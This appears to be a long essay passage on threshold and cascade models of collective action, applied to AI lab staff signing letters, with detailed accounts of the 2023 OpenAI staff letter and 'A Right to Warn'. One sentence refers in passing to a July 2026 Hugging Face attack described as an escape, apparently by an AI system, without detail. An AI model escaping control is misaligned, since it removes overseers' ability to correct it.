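Colleagues reading a list of names can reason in the same way. Many safety researchers took their jobs because they were already worried about AI, so their signatures surprise nobody. A signature is more surprising from a capabilities leader, someone in charge of making models more powerful, whose career depends on moving quickly. The table uses invented numbers to show how much a reader should learn from each signature if they start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the danger is real.

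| Person | Chance of signing if the danger is real | Chance of signing if it is not | Reader's estimate after they sign | Reader's estimate if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Capabilities leader | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |

The capabilities leader's signature changes the reader's mind, while the safety researcher's barely affects it. On these numbers, a safety researcher's refusal to sign is also more informative than their signature. If most of a lab's safety staff read a letter about safety and declined to sign, their colleagues would have good reason to doubt the letter, unless fear explained the refusals.

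Safety researchers may, however, know far more about the danger than anyone else. The strength of a person's signature as evidence depends on how many times more likely they are to sign if the danger is real than if it isn't. Expertise raises that ratio, while a standing commitment to the cause lowers it. A safety researcher who turns down most petitions could therefore be more persuasive than an executive with business reasons for wanting rivals to slow down.

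Lohmann was more optimistic than Bikhchandani and his co-authors about how much a crowd can learn. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, she studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 and argued that they made public some of the hidden information about East Germany's communist regime. In *Collective Action Cascades* (2000), she described disorderly mass behavior as a by-product of a powerful mechanism for pooling scattered information. In the 70% model, by contrast, pooling stops after a few people.

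The two views are probably compatible, because they make different assumptions about who takes part. When everyone has the same stakes, people soon stop learning from additional participants, but when stakes differ, even the five-hundredth signature can be informative if it comes from someone nobody expected to sign.

### Availability cascades

People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combines this heuristic with the social pressures that Kuran had studied earlier. It defines an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process of collective belief formation, in which people express a perception, its growing presence in public discussion makes it seem more plausible, and more people then express it.

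Some of those people sincerely learn from what others appear to believe. Others falsify their preferences to win approval or avoid disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein call this a reputational cascade, and they expect the two motives to reinforce each other. A striking event usually starts the process, and activists can help by directing attention to particular cases. Environmental groups did this with the Chernobyl disaster, and companies that wanted limits on lawsuits did it with unusually large damages awards. The process can be valuable if it gets people to discuss a long-neglected problem, but it can also leave them with a lasting false belief.

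The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of vivid event that could start an availability cascade among lab employees. Someone who has heard the story from forty colleagues may think such escapes are common, even though all forty described the same incident. A cascade could also suppress concern. At a lab where people routinely joke about predictions of doom, an employee may come to find the danger implausible, or learn to keep quiet about it, without having heard an argument against it.

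### Common knowledge

Sometimes nobody acts even though enough people are willing to and they know it. This can happen when they lack common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) models people who tell their contacts in a network how willing they are to join an action that is worthwhile only if enough others join.

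In a small example of the problem, four colleagues, Anna, Ben, Carla and Dev, must decide at the same moment whether to sign a letter. Each has a threshold of 2, so each will sign only if sure that at least two of the others will. They talk in a ring. Anna and Carla each talk to Ben and Dev, but Anna and Carla don't talk to each other, and neither do Ben and Dev. All four know who talks to whom.

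All four are willing. Anna knows that Ben and Dev are willing, which makes three with her, and three would be enough. But she doesn't know whether Carla is willing. If Carla were unwilling, Ben would know of only one willing person besides himself, and he would not take the risk. Anna can't rule this out, so she can't count on Ben, and she does not sign. The others reason the same way, and nobody signs.

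Four pairs of people could also talk in a different arrangement, in which Anna, Ben and Carla all talk to one another and Dev talks only to Carla. Anna, Ben and Carla then each know that the other two are willing, and each knows that the others know. They can sign together without anyone becoming more willing or having to go first, and Dev can join once he sees their names. An eager group that would never act in Granovetter's model, because nobody would go first, can therefore act if its members have common knowledge of their willingness.

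Chwe found that, in general, communication helps people coordinate in exactly two ways. It tells later participants about earlier ones, and it creates common knowledge among those who must act at the same stage. A running list of signatures does the first, but people who would sign only together also need common knowledge.

*Collective Action Through Common Knowledge Using A Facebook Model* (Korkmaz, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2014) changes one of Chwe's assumptions. In its model, people know only the part of the network near them, and they post their willingness on each other's Facebook pages, where friends of friends can read it. In one example, five people are connected in a ring, and each needs three others to act. Each learns that all the others are willing, but nobody acts because they can't tell whether the others have learned it too. When the same number of ties is arranged differently,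 all five act.

The closest equivalent at a lab is internal chat. If an organizer sends fifty private messages, each recipient learns that the organizer is worried, but not who else has heard. If the organizer instead posts in a channel with a visible member list, all fifty can also see that the others could read it. Replies and reactions make this clearer. Managers may be reading too, so a post that helps people coordinate can also expose its author to punishment. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a common-knowledge reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter.

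### Who sees whom

Most acts are less visible than a public letter. An employee who refuses a task may influence only a few teammates, so whether others follow depends on who knows whom. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, the sociologist Watts (2002) studied a model in which people watch only their own contacts and act once a certain fraction of them have acted. He called a person vulnerable if one contact acting is enough to make them act too.

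A single first mover can start a very large cascade only if vulnerable people are connected to one another across the whole network. Let p(k) be the share of people with k contacts, ρ(k) the probability that such a person is vulnerable, and z the average number of contacts. Watts's cascade condition, summing over every value of k, is

Σ k(k − 1) ρ(k) p(k) > z.

The condition resembles the one for an epidemic, in which each case must cause more than one new case on average. Here, each tie to a person must lead to more than one further tie on average, counting only the further ties of people who are vulnerable.

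Having too few or too many contacts can prevent a large cascade. Suppose everyone acts once 18% of their contacts have, a threshold that Watts used. Someone with five contacts will act after one of them does, because one in five is 20%, but someone with six won't, because one in six is about 17%. In random networks with this threshold, large cascades are possible only if people have between about one and six contacts on average. With fewer contacts, the network splits into disconnected groups, and with more, most people have too many contacts for one person's act to move them.

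In Watts's simulations near the upper limit, only one of 1,000 trials produced a large cascade, which spread through almost the whole network. Nothing about the act that started it distinguished that act in advance from those that failed to start a large cascade. More varied thresholds made large cascades possible in more kinds of network, which fits Granovetter's result for a single crowd.

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagions from complex ones. News is a simple contagion, because a person needs to hear it from only one source. A costly, risky or controversial act is usually a complex contagion, because people want to see it from two or more sources before they copy it. Five requests from the same friend count as one source. Centola and Macy suggested that additional sources matter because more participants can make an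 act less costly, more credible or more legitimate, and because emotions can build up when people gather.

A single tie between distant groups can spread news quickly, because it reaches people who would not otherwise have heard. But if everyone in the second group has a threshold of 2, one friendship with someone in the first group can't spread an act. The act needs what Centola and Macy call a wide bridge, made of several overlapping ties, so that someone in the second group sees at least two people acting. In their model, replacing local ties with random long ones could stop such an act from spreading, and fewer replacements were needed when people's thresholds were higher.

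Their result depends on people following their thresholds closely. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) argues that long ties speed up the spread when people sometimes act with fewer active contacts than their threshold requires. Macy and Evtushenko's simulations also showed that a little randomness can keep a cascade going past a gap. How much randomness to expect at a lab is unclear. People may sign a letter on impulse, but they probably resign on impulse less often.

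### Ties within and between labs

Nobody designed these models for AI labs, so applying them to labs is inference. Employees on a close-knit team see several of the same people every day, which gives them the repeated confirmation that a risky act requires. If Centola and Macy are right, signatures and refusals should cluster by team, with most people on some teams taking part and almost no one on others. That closeness could also keep a team silent, because a worried employee on a quiet team sees several trusted colleagues who appear unconcerned.

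Large companies may also resemble Watts's networks in which people have too many ties for one act to spread easily. An employee who follows 50 colleagues in chat and has a threshold of 18% would act only after seeing nine of them act. One refusal would have no visible effect, and the company would look stable until enough people happened to act at about the same time.

Ties between rival labs are probably sparser, consisting largely of old friendships and contacts with former colleagues. One friend can carry news of a firing between labs, but it may take several to persuade someone to refuse work. People who change employers as a group, as three founders of Thinking Machines Lab did when they returned to OpenAI, could form a wider bridge if they stay close to the colleagues they left. *Complex contagions* (2022) notes that wide bridges can also form over long distances on social media. A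 group chat with a dozen members from each of two labs might therefore do more to spread a refusal than a hundred separate friendships.

### Anonymous signatures, public tallies and famous signers

When a letter is public, an employee can respond to the whole list of signatories, not just to close colleagues. The three ways in which one signature might lead to another then give different predictions.

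| Feature of the letter | If signatures provide safety | If signatures provide evidence | If publicity creates common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous signatures | Give named signers little cover | Persuade more if organizers confirm each signer's role | Can still reveal how widespread the concern is |
| Public tally | The count at the reader's own lab matters most | The first few choices matter most | Has more effect than the same figure shared privately |
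| Famous signers | Help if they protect colleagues at their own lab | Help if they are well informed and unexpected | Help by attracting attention |

Anonymous signers do little to protect named ones, because a company can punish only the people it can identify. About half the signers of *A Right to Warn* were anonymous, so if fear was the main obstacle, their signatures should have led few others to sign by name. The signatures' value as evidence would depend on whether readers could tell if an anonymous signer was a capabilities leader or a safety researcher. An anonymous count that everyone trusts can create common knowledge that many colleagues are worried. But a hesitant employee also needs to know whether those colleagues would act openly alongside others, and an anonymous signature doesn't show that.

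The timing of signatures is another test. If people mainly want safety in numbers, signing at each lab should speed up as that lab's own count rises, even if little is happening elsewhere. If people are copying one another's judgment, hiding the list until a closing date would give a better measure of opinion, just as the Sanhedrin's junior judges voted first so that they would not follow their seniors. If people lack common knowledge, publishing the count should cause a jump in signatures even among employees who had already heard the figure privately.

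A live tally can also lead people to delay joining. Battaglini and Palfrey argue in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* that early participation encourages others by making success look more likely, while a slow start discourages them. People therefore have a reason to wait and watch the count, in addition to the usual temptation to let others act. If many employees wait for this reason, the tally will understate support in the first days, when it most influences expectations.

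A famous person's act may move few others. In Watts's model, the best-connected people are far more likely than average to start a large cascade when ties are sparse and unevenly distributed, but they have little advantage in a dense network where most people have a similar number of contacts. Siegel's *Social Networks and Collective Action* likewise found that the effect of elites depends on the structure of the network and on how motivated its members already are. A celebrated scientist outside the labs who has warned about AI for years would draw attention to a letter but give employees no protection and little new evidence.

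## What evidence is there that people act on thresholds?

Real protests can't easily show whether people respond to how many others have acted, because nobody can rerun a protest with fewer early participants. The most convincing tests are experiments in which researchers control what people see or believe about others. None of the main experiments took place at an AI company, and most involved choices with far lower stakes than signing a letter that might get them fired.

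### Eight histories of one market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran several copies of the same music market in parallel. On their website, 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned these visitors to eight separate "worlds", each of which started with no downloads and kept its own counts.

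The counts influenced people's choices. In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than in the group that chose independently, and a song's share of downloads varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

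*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later version with 12,207 participants, in which the experimenters inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

The song-download experiments are strong evidence that a visible tally influences people, but weaker evidence that people act on thresholds. Downloading a song carried no risk, and nobody measured how many earlier downloads it took for a given person to download one. The experiments bear on open letters mainly because each letter is released only once, so we can't see how else it might have gone. Salganik and colleagues pointed out that success tends to look predictable afterwards even when another run would have gone differently. A letter with a thousand signatures may have outdone one with fifty mainly because of who happened to read each on the first morning.

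### How large a minority can overturn a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many determined people it takes to change what a group already does. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met a random partner, looked at a picture of a face, and typed a name for it. Partners earned money if they typed the same name and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name, although participants could see only their own and their partners' choices. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

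These committed minorities failed in all five groups where they made up less than 25% of the total, including one where they reached 21%. By the end, an average of only 6% of the other participants in those groups were using the new name. In all five groups with minorities of 25% to 31%, most of the other participants adopted it. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

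The 25% figure is a threshold for the group, and individual thresholds in the researchers' model are above 50%. Each person uses whichever name would earn them the most against their recent partners, so someone who remembers 12 encounters switches when more than half of those partners used the new name. The group can tip at about half that level because partners are random, and a few people will meet mostly confederates by chance. If confederates make up 15% of the group, the chance that at least seven of a person's 12 partners are confederates is about 0.07%. At 25% it is about 1.4%, or 20 times higher. Each person who switches then makes it more likely that others will meet a majority using the new name.

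Centola and colleagues did not expect 25% to apply everywhere, and in their model the tipping point depended on the length of people's memories. The experiment paid people to match each other and gave them no reason to care which name won. The confederates never gave up, and nobody could dismiss them. A safety letter differs in all these ways, so the result is little help in estimating how many signatures a letter would need.

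### Correcting a mistaken belief

If people hide their views because they think others disagree, telling them what others actually think should change what they do. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested this in *Misperceived Social Norms*. They recruited 500 married men in Riyadh, aged 18 to 35, and surveyed them anonymously in sessions of 30 people from the same area. 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many others in their session agreed.

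The researchers told half the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Hearing the figure raised the share who chose the service from 23% to 32%. The increase came from men who had underestimated support. Three to five months later, about 16% of the wives of informed men had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The study was too small to detect a change in employment.

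A Saudi survey company tried a similar message on about 300 women who were looking for work. When it told them about men's actual support, the share who chose a better-paid job outside the home over the same work at home rose from 18% to about 33%. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's employment.

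These results fit Kuran's account of preference falsification, but the men learned about other people's opinions rather than their actions. Their main obstacle was fear of disapproval from people like themselves, and learning that those people approved removed it. If an employee learns that 87% of colleagues share a worry, the employer may still punish the first person to voice it. Publishing an anonymous staff survey would therefore remove only part of the reason for silence.

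### A larger crowd can keep people at home

The best experiment on an actual protest contradicts the usual threshold model. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues studied the march that Hong Kong's democracy movement held every July 1. A week before the 2016 march, they asked students at one university whether they planned to go, and paid them for accurate guesses about how many others in the study planned to. In fact, 17% planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two thirds of the students this figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone. 1,234 students completed all three surveys.

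The students' guesses varied widely, so the figure was higher than some and lower than others. Students who had guessed too low raised their forecast of how many fellow students would march by about 4.5 points, compared with similar students who did not receive the figure. They became less likely to march, the opposite of what a threshold model implies. Students who had guessed too high lowered their forecast by about 9.5 points and became more likely to march.

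| Student's guess | Received the 17% figure? | Number who marched | Share who marched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | No | 10 of 288 | 3.5% |
| Too low | Yes | 8 of 585 | 1.4% |
| Too high | No | 1 of 113 | 0.9% |
| Too high | Yes | 18 of 248 | 7.3% |

Only 37 students marched, and one of the comparison groups contained a single marcher, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The 2.1-point fall among students who had guessed too low is significant only at the 10% level, while the evidence for the 6.4-point rise among the others is much stronger. The result is hard to explain as an attempt to please the researchers, because students who took the figure as a hint should have copied the majority. Students would also have been more likely to go if a higher figure had made the movement look more worthwhile.

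Cantoni and colleagues offered three explanations, with suggestive evidence for each. Some students may have skipped the march because they would benefit from a good turnout whether or not they joined. More altruistic students were more likely to march, even among those with similar politics, which fits this. Students also thought that a larger march was more likely to provoke a government crackdown. Finally, joining a small march shows more commitment. The students who marched after learning that the crowd would be smaller than they had thought had friends with especially strong anti-authoritarian views, whom they may have wanted to impress.

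The figure told students about the plans of people they mostly did not know. Most probably already knew whether their close friends were going, so the experiment does not rule out that friends encourage each other while strangers have the opposite effect. Cantoni and colleagues cite a study of student protests in Chile in which peers' participation made students more likely to take part. They expected larger crowds to discourage people mainly in long-running movements that the authorities partly tolerate, and much less in a single uprising that will either topple a government or fail. A series of staff letters at a lab is more like the long-running movement, whereas a walkout over one imminent release may be more like the uprising.

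Taking part can also affect what people do later. In a related experiment, *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2019), students whom the researchers had indirectly paid to attend one Hong Kong march were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political views had not changed. Signing once may therefore make it easier for someone to sign again, whether or not it influences anyone else.

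### What free-riding does to the model

People free-ride when they leave the effort and risk to others but expect to share the benefits. A free-rider can have an upper limit as well as a threshold, joining only when enough others have acted to make it safe, but not so many that their own contribution seems unnecessary.

As before, let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower. Let U(x) be the share whose upper limit is x or lower, so that participation of x is already too much for them. The rule for the next round becomes

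r(t+1) = F(r(t)) − U(r(t)).

F never falls as participation rises, but F minus U can. Where F minus U falls, each extra participant discourages others, so one person's act can't start a cascade.

Suppose 100 employees have thresholds from 0 to 99, like Granovetter's first crowd, but all of them think 40 signatures would be enough to make management listen, so each will sign only if fewer than 40 others have. The cascade runs up to the 40th signature and stops. An outsider could easily mistake the silence of the other 60 for disagreement or fear.

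In a simultaneous action such as a walkout, people must decide whether to join based on a forecast of turnout. If all 100 people will join only when they expect fewer than 40 others, everyone joins when the forecast is ten and no one does when it is 90. Organizers who exaggerate the expected turnout would then reduce it.

The amount of free-riding to expect at a lab probably depends on the goal. A few hundred signatures may seem enough to show that staff are worried, so an employee who agrees may see no need to add another. Stopping work on a model might require most of the people building it to refuse, so each of them would have reason to think their own refusal matters even after many others have refused.

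### Chance in large and small groups

To let people act early or late in their simulations, Macy and Evtushenko replaced Granovetter's all-or-nothing rule with a probability. If a person's threshold is T% and L% of the group is active, the chance that the person acts in the next round is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where m sets how closely people follow their thresholds. With m = 0.2, the value in most of their simulations, someone with a threshold of 25% has a 27% chance of acting when 20% of the group is active. When nobody is active, the chance is 0.7%.

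That small chance matters much more in a large group. If everyone in a group of 1,000 has a threshold of 25%, about seven people will still act in the first round. In a group of five, such as five frontier labs, the chance that at least one member will is about 3%.

Macy and Evtushenko also reran Granovetter's most sensitive case, in which thresholds average 25% with a standard deviation of 12.2%. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the simulated groups of 100 reached almost full participation and the rest stalled. With some randomness in people's decisions, these groups reached full participation within about 25 rounds, and groups of 1,000 did so within ten. Groups of ten remained nearly as unpredictable as before. Randomness never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded, so Macy and Evtushenko concluded that unexpected successes are probably due more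 to someone acting out of character, and unexpected failures more to who happened to be in the group.

These results come from simulations, not observations of people, and the model omits punishment. If a company dismisses the seven people who act early before anyone joins them, the next round starts with no participants, and the remaining employees have a new reason to wait.

### Thresholds in the Spanish protests

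Social media data let researchers look for thresholds in real protests. In *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network*, Gonzalez-Bailon, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues (2011) studied the demonstrations that began in 59 Spanish cities on May 15, 2011, by tracking 87,569 Twitter users and 581,750 protest messages over 30 days. They estimated each user's threshold as the share of accounts the user followed that had already posted about the protests when the user first did.

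The estimated thresholds were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, with peaks at 0 and 0.5. Most users first posted after a burst of activity among the accounts they followed, but those with the lowest estimates did not seem to need one. These results look much like Granovetter's model.

The sampling method weakens that conclusion. The researchers started from people who had posted about the protests, and only about 2% of the users in the data stayed silent throughout. A test of influence needs a comparison group of people who saw their contacts join but never joined themselves, and the data contain very few of them. Part of the peak at 0.5 may also be arithmetic, since someone who follows two accounts can only score 0, 0.5 or 1.

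Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues acknowledged that they might have overestimated influence, because people tend to follow others like themselves and many users were also hearing about the protests elsewhere. They checked whether more people joined without active contacts once the news media began covering the protests, and found no increase. But television may have prompted someone to post just after prompting half of that person's contacts. The calculation would give this person a threshold of 0.5 even if the contacts had no effect.

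### The same news and similar people

The economist Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem in 1993. People in a group may behave alike because they influence one another, or because they have similar backgrounds or face the same circumstances. Manski compared the problem to watching a person and their mirror image move together without knowing which causes the other to move.

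Some simple algebra shows why the final numbers can't settle the matter. Let a be the share of a lab's employees who would sign a letter without any influence from others. Suppose each extra percentage point of participation raises everyone's chance of signing by b points. Participation r then satisfies r = a + br, which gives

r = a/(1 − b).

If 20% of a lab's employees sign, all of them might have signed without any influence from their colleagues. Or only 10% might have signed on their own, in which case influence doubled the number of signatures. Comparing this lab with one where 40% signed doesn't show which explanation is right, because the second lab may have had twice the share of employees who already agreed.

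The order of signatures is limited evidence of people's thresholds, because someone who signs after n others has a threshold of at most n, and possibly lower. Suppose 100 employees would all sign alone, but they open the organizers' email at different times during a week. The count rises steadily from 1 to 100. A researcher who sets each person's threshold equal to the number of earlier signatures would find one person at every threshold from 0 to 99, as in Granovetter's first crowd, even though nobody influenced anyone. If people sometimes sign on impulse, as in the revised model, their thresholds may even be higher than n.

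Researchers can also misjudge a person's threshold if they ignore who that person's contacts are. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, simulated people who all needed the same share of their contacts to act before they would. These people still joined at very different levels of overall participation, because their contacts joined at different times. An employee who signs late may be no more reluctant than the early signers, and may just work on a team with few of them.

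Researchers could narrow the range of a signer's possible thresholds if they knew when that person had earlier looked at the letter and decided not to sign. An employee who reads the list at 120 names without signing, then signs when it reaches 300, has a threshold between 121 and 300, provided that only the count changed their mind.

### Four checks for a real case

It is easiest to start with the order and timing of the acts. A signature can influence only later ones, so a dated log is much more useful than a final alphabetical list. People who signed before a letter was public can't have been responding to its public tally, although an organizer may have told them privately who else had agreed.

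The later participants must also have been able to see the earlier acts, which rules out confidential complaints and most quiet refusals. It helps to know what people believed at the time, because the students in Hong Kong responded to their forecasts of the crowd's size, which were often wrong.

If a common shock, such as a security incident or a dismissal, explains a burst of activity, even employees who haven't seen a colleague act should respond soon after the news, and the response should fade as the news does. A cascade is more likely if activity keeps growing after interest in the event has died down, and if that growth follows the number of people at each lab who have already acted. A shock can also start a cascade by prompting a few people whom others then follow, so finding a shock doesn't rule out influence.

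The most demanding check is to compare people who saw the earlier acts with similar people who didn't. Employees on leave, or a team that received the invitation a day late, might provide a comparison, but the groups have to be alike in other respects. Members of a safety discussion channel will see more signatures than their colleagues, but they were probably already more willing to sign. Organizers could avoid this problem by showing the running count to a random half of the employees who open a letter. If those employees signed more often than the rest, the count would be encouraging people to sign, and if they signed less often, it would be discouraging them, as it seems to have done in Hong Kong.

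## What did staff letters show before July 2026?

Employees of AI companies signed several prominent letters between 2018 and early 2026. The six in the table made very different demands, and some were much riskier to sign than others, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many employees cared.

| Letter | Signers | Share of eligible staff | Anonymity | Cost of signing | Demand | Outcome |
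|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | About 5% of Google | Names not published | Moderate | Cancel a Pentagon contract and never build warfare technology | Google let the contract lapse and banned AI for weapons until 2025 |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Hundreds, including lab leaders | Not meaningful, since most signers were outside the labs | Named | Close to zero | None of any employer | No lab had to do anything |
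| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | 747 | 97% | Named | Low, perhaps lower than not signing | All directors resign and Sam Altman returns | Altman returned and one director stayed |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13, of whom five were current staff | Under 1% of OpenAI | Six anonymous | High | Four protections for employees who criticize their company | California law later covered part of this |
| Support for SB 1047, September 2024 | More than 100 current and former staff | Small at every lab | Signed in a personal capacity | Varied by employer | The governor signs the bill | Veto |
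| We Will Not Be Divided, 2026 | Nearly 1,000 | About 0.3% of Google and 1–2% of OpenAI on February 28 | About half anonymous | Moderate | Keep refusing two military uses of AI | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon |

### Letters that the bosses signed

The 22-word Statement on AI Risk, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks". It didn't mention a pause in AI development, which an earlier open letter had called for. Fortune (2023) noted that many leading figures signed the statement but not the earlier letter, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Anthropic president Daniela Amodei.

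An employee who signed the statement was publicly agreeing with the head of the company. The chance of punishment was close to zero however many others had signed, so these signatures are almost no evidence of employees' thresholds. The statement may have lowered the thresholds for later letters by making the worry respectable. A year later, the signers of Right to Warn could point out that AI companies had acknowledged the risks themselves.

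OpenAI's senior staff also headed the letter of November 2023, but this one was an ultimatum. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company had fired Altman on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The signers wrote that they might resign and join him at Microsoft, and that they would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president.

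None of these demands was a safety measure. The board had the power to remove the chief executive to hold the company to its mission, and the signers wanted to reverse its use of that power. The letter matters here because it came closer than any other to full participation.

### The OpenAI letter hour by hour

Many employees had decided to resign before there was a letter to sign. Microsoft's technology chief wrote in an email that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign, according to GeekWire's review of court filings from a later lawsuit. On Sunday night Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, told staff that Altman would not return. Dozens then announced internally that they were quitting, according to The Information.

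The table puts the later events in Pacific time and takes OpenAI's workforce as 770.

| Monday, November 20 | Event or number of signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12:17 a.m. | News that Microsoft is hiring Altman and Brockman | |
| Before 6 a.m. | 505 | 66% |
| 8:45 or 11:45 a.m. | More than 650 | 84% |
| 11:11 a.m. or 2:11 p.m. | More than 700 | 91% |
| 2:10 p.m. | 738 | 96% |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% |

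The Information's dated headlines give the time of the Microsoft news, and VentureBeat gives the first count. The two counts with alternative times come from Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, which gives no time zone. The earlier time in each pair is right if Maginative used Eastern time. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, a copy of a WIRED report, gives the count of 738, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives the final count.

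The letter mentions Microsoft's new subsidiary, so its final text can't have been written much before midnight. If signing began at midnight, then on average about 16% of those who had not yet signed did so each hour until 6 a.m., and about 23% each hour from then until 2:10 p.m. A threshold model predicts this kind of acceleration, but many employees were presumably asleep before 6 a.m., which would produce the same pattern even if employees didn't influence each other.

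The first 505 signers can't have been responding to press reports of the count, although they may have seen one another's names on the letter. Many had threatened to resign before the letter existed, so much of the signing that night was probably a response to a common shock. The board had removed a popular chief executive without a detailed explanation, and everyone found out the same afternoon.

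The order of the names may have helped too. Twelve senior people were listed first on the letter, including Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman and now publicly regretted it. By Lohmann's reasoning, his signature was the most informative one possible, since he was one of the few people who knew the board's reasons. Employees could also see from it that the board was splitting, which made success more likely.

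### A job offer, a share sale and a short list of absentees

Microsoft's offer of a job to every OpenAI employee reduced L, the loss from punishment. By Saturday evening, Microsoft had the papers for a new subsidiary ready to file. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later confirmed in a deposition that the company had estimated the cost of hiring the staff at roughly $25 billion, according to GeekWire. That would have matched their pay and unvested equity, at about $32 million for each of 770 people.

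Employees knew much less about Microsoft's offer to hire them at the time. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarizes a Business Insider report in which staff described the offer as verbal and not binding. One doubted that Microsoft would pay for the equity they would lose. The offer can't explain why dozens quit on Sunday night, before it was public. It probably mattered more to people who wanted Altman back but could not afford to be out of work.

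The share sale affected v, the value of speaking. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares at an $86 billion valuation when Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Equity is normally a reason to keep quiet, because a critic may lose it, but that weekend employees stood to lose it if they did nothing and the company fell apart. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* recounts that one of them told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. Investors had the same interest, and Fortune (2023) understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the petition.

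Money alone doesn't explain why so many employees signed. Four hundred resignations would have crippled the company, so an employee who cared only about the shares could have left the signing to others. Such free-riding should have stopped the count well short of 747, but it didn't, either because signing had so few downsides or because not signing had begun to have some.

Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that many had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. This reverses the usual model, since the danger comes from not signing and grows as more people sign. Suppose an employee rates the discomfort of signing at 1 and the loss they would suffer if Altman returned and noticed their name was missing at 2. If they take the chance of that loss to be the share of colleagues who have signed,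 they will sign once that share passes 50%.

On these invented numbers, pressure would not have moved anyone until 385 people had signed, so it explains the last few hundred signatures better than the first few hundred. Later departures are loosely consistent with this. By September 2024, at least 24 of the first 505 signers (about 5%) had left OpenAI, compared with about 12% of the other 265 employees, nearly all of whom signed later that Monday. People who hesitated seem to have been less attached to the company or its chief executive, though some of the later signers may have been asleep rather than hesitant.

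Nobody had to carry out the threat. At the end of Monday the remaining directors were still refusing to resign, and seemed ready to find out how many staff would really quit. Altman's return was settled on Tuesday night, with a new board that included one of the old directors. A former employee told Business Insider that the plan to join Microsoft was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". So 97% is the share of staff who would sign a threat to resign under these conditions. The share who would have resigned is unknown; given what happened on Sunday, it was certainly above zero, but it could have been far below 97%.

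### Seven months later, four signatures

In June 2024, four current OpenAI employees anonymously signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had grown since November 2023 and must have employed about a thousand people or more. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee who signed by name. The other eight signers were former employees, six of whom gave their names.

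The signers asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested equity
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture in which employees may criticize openly while protecting trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

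These demands were far more modest than replacing the board, but signing was much riskier. OpenAI had only just dropped its non-disparagement terms. No rival had promised jobs to the signers, no executive headed the list, and success would not have made anybody richer. In the inequality, L was large, q was high because there were few other signers to hide among, and v depended almost entirely on how much the signer cared about the issue.

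Participation fell from 97% in the first letter to under half a percent in Right to Warn, as signing became riskier. The two letters are a poor experiment on one workforce, though, because Right to Warn does not seem to have been an open petition. Its published page has a contact address but no form for adding a name, so the 13 signatures are little guide to how many people would have joined. They are weak evidence of a failed cascade, and the anonymity is better evidence of fear.

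Confidentiality also limited what a signature could convey. Platformer observed that the letter's specific accusations were thin, possibly because, as the letter indicated, the signers' agreements prevented them from saying more. A colleague who had not seen the same evidence learned only that 13 people were worried. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, still cited the letter when they wrote to Altman that summer. SB 53 later gave some lab employees two things the signers had complained were missing, an anonymous reporting channel and protection for reporting dangers that break no law.

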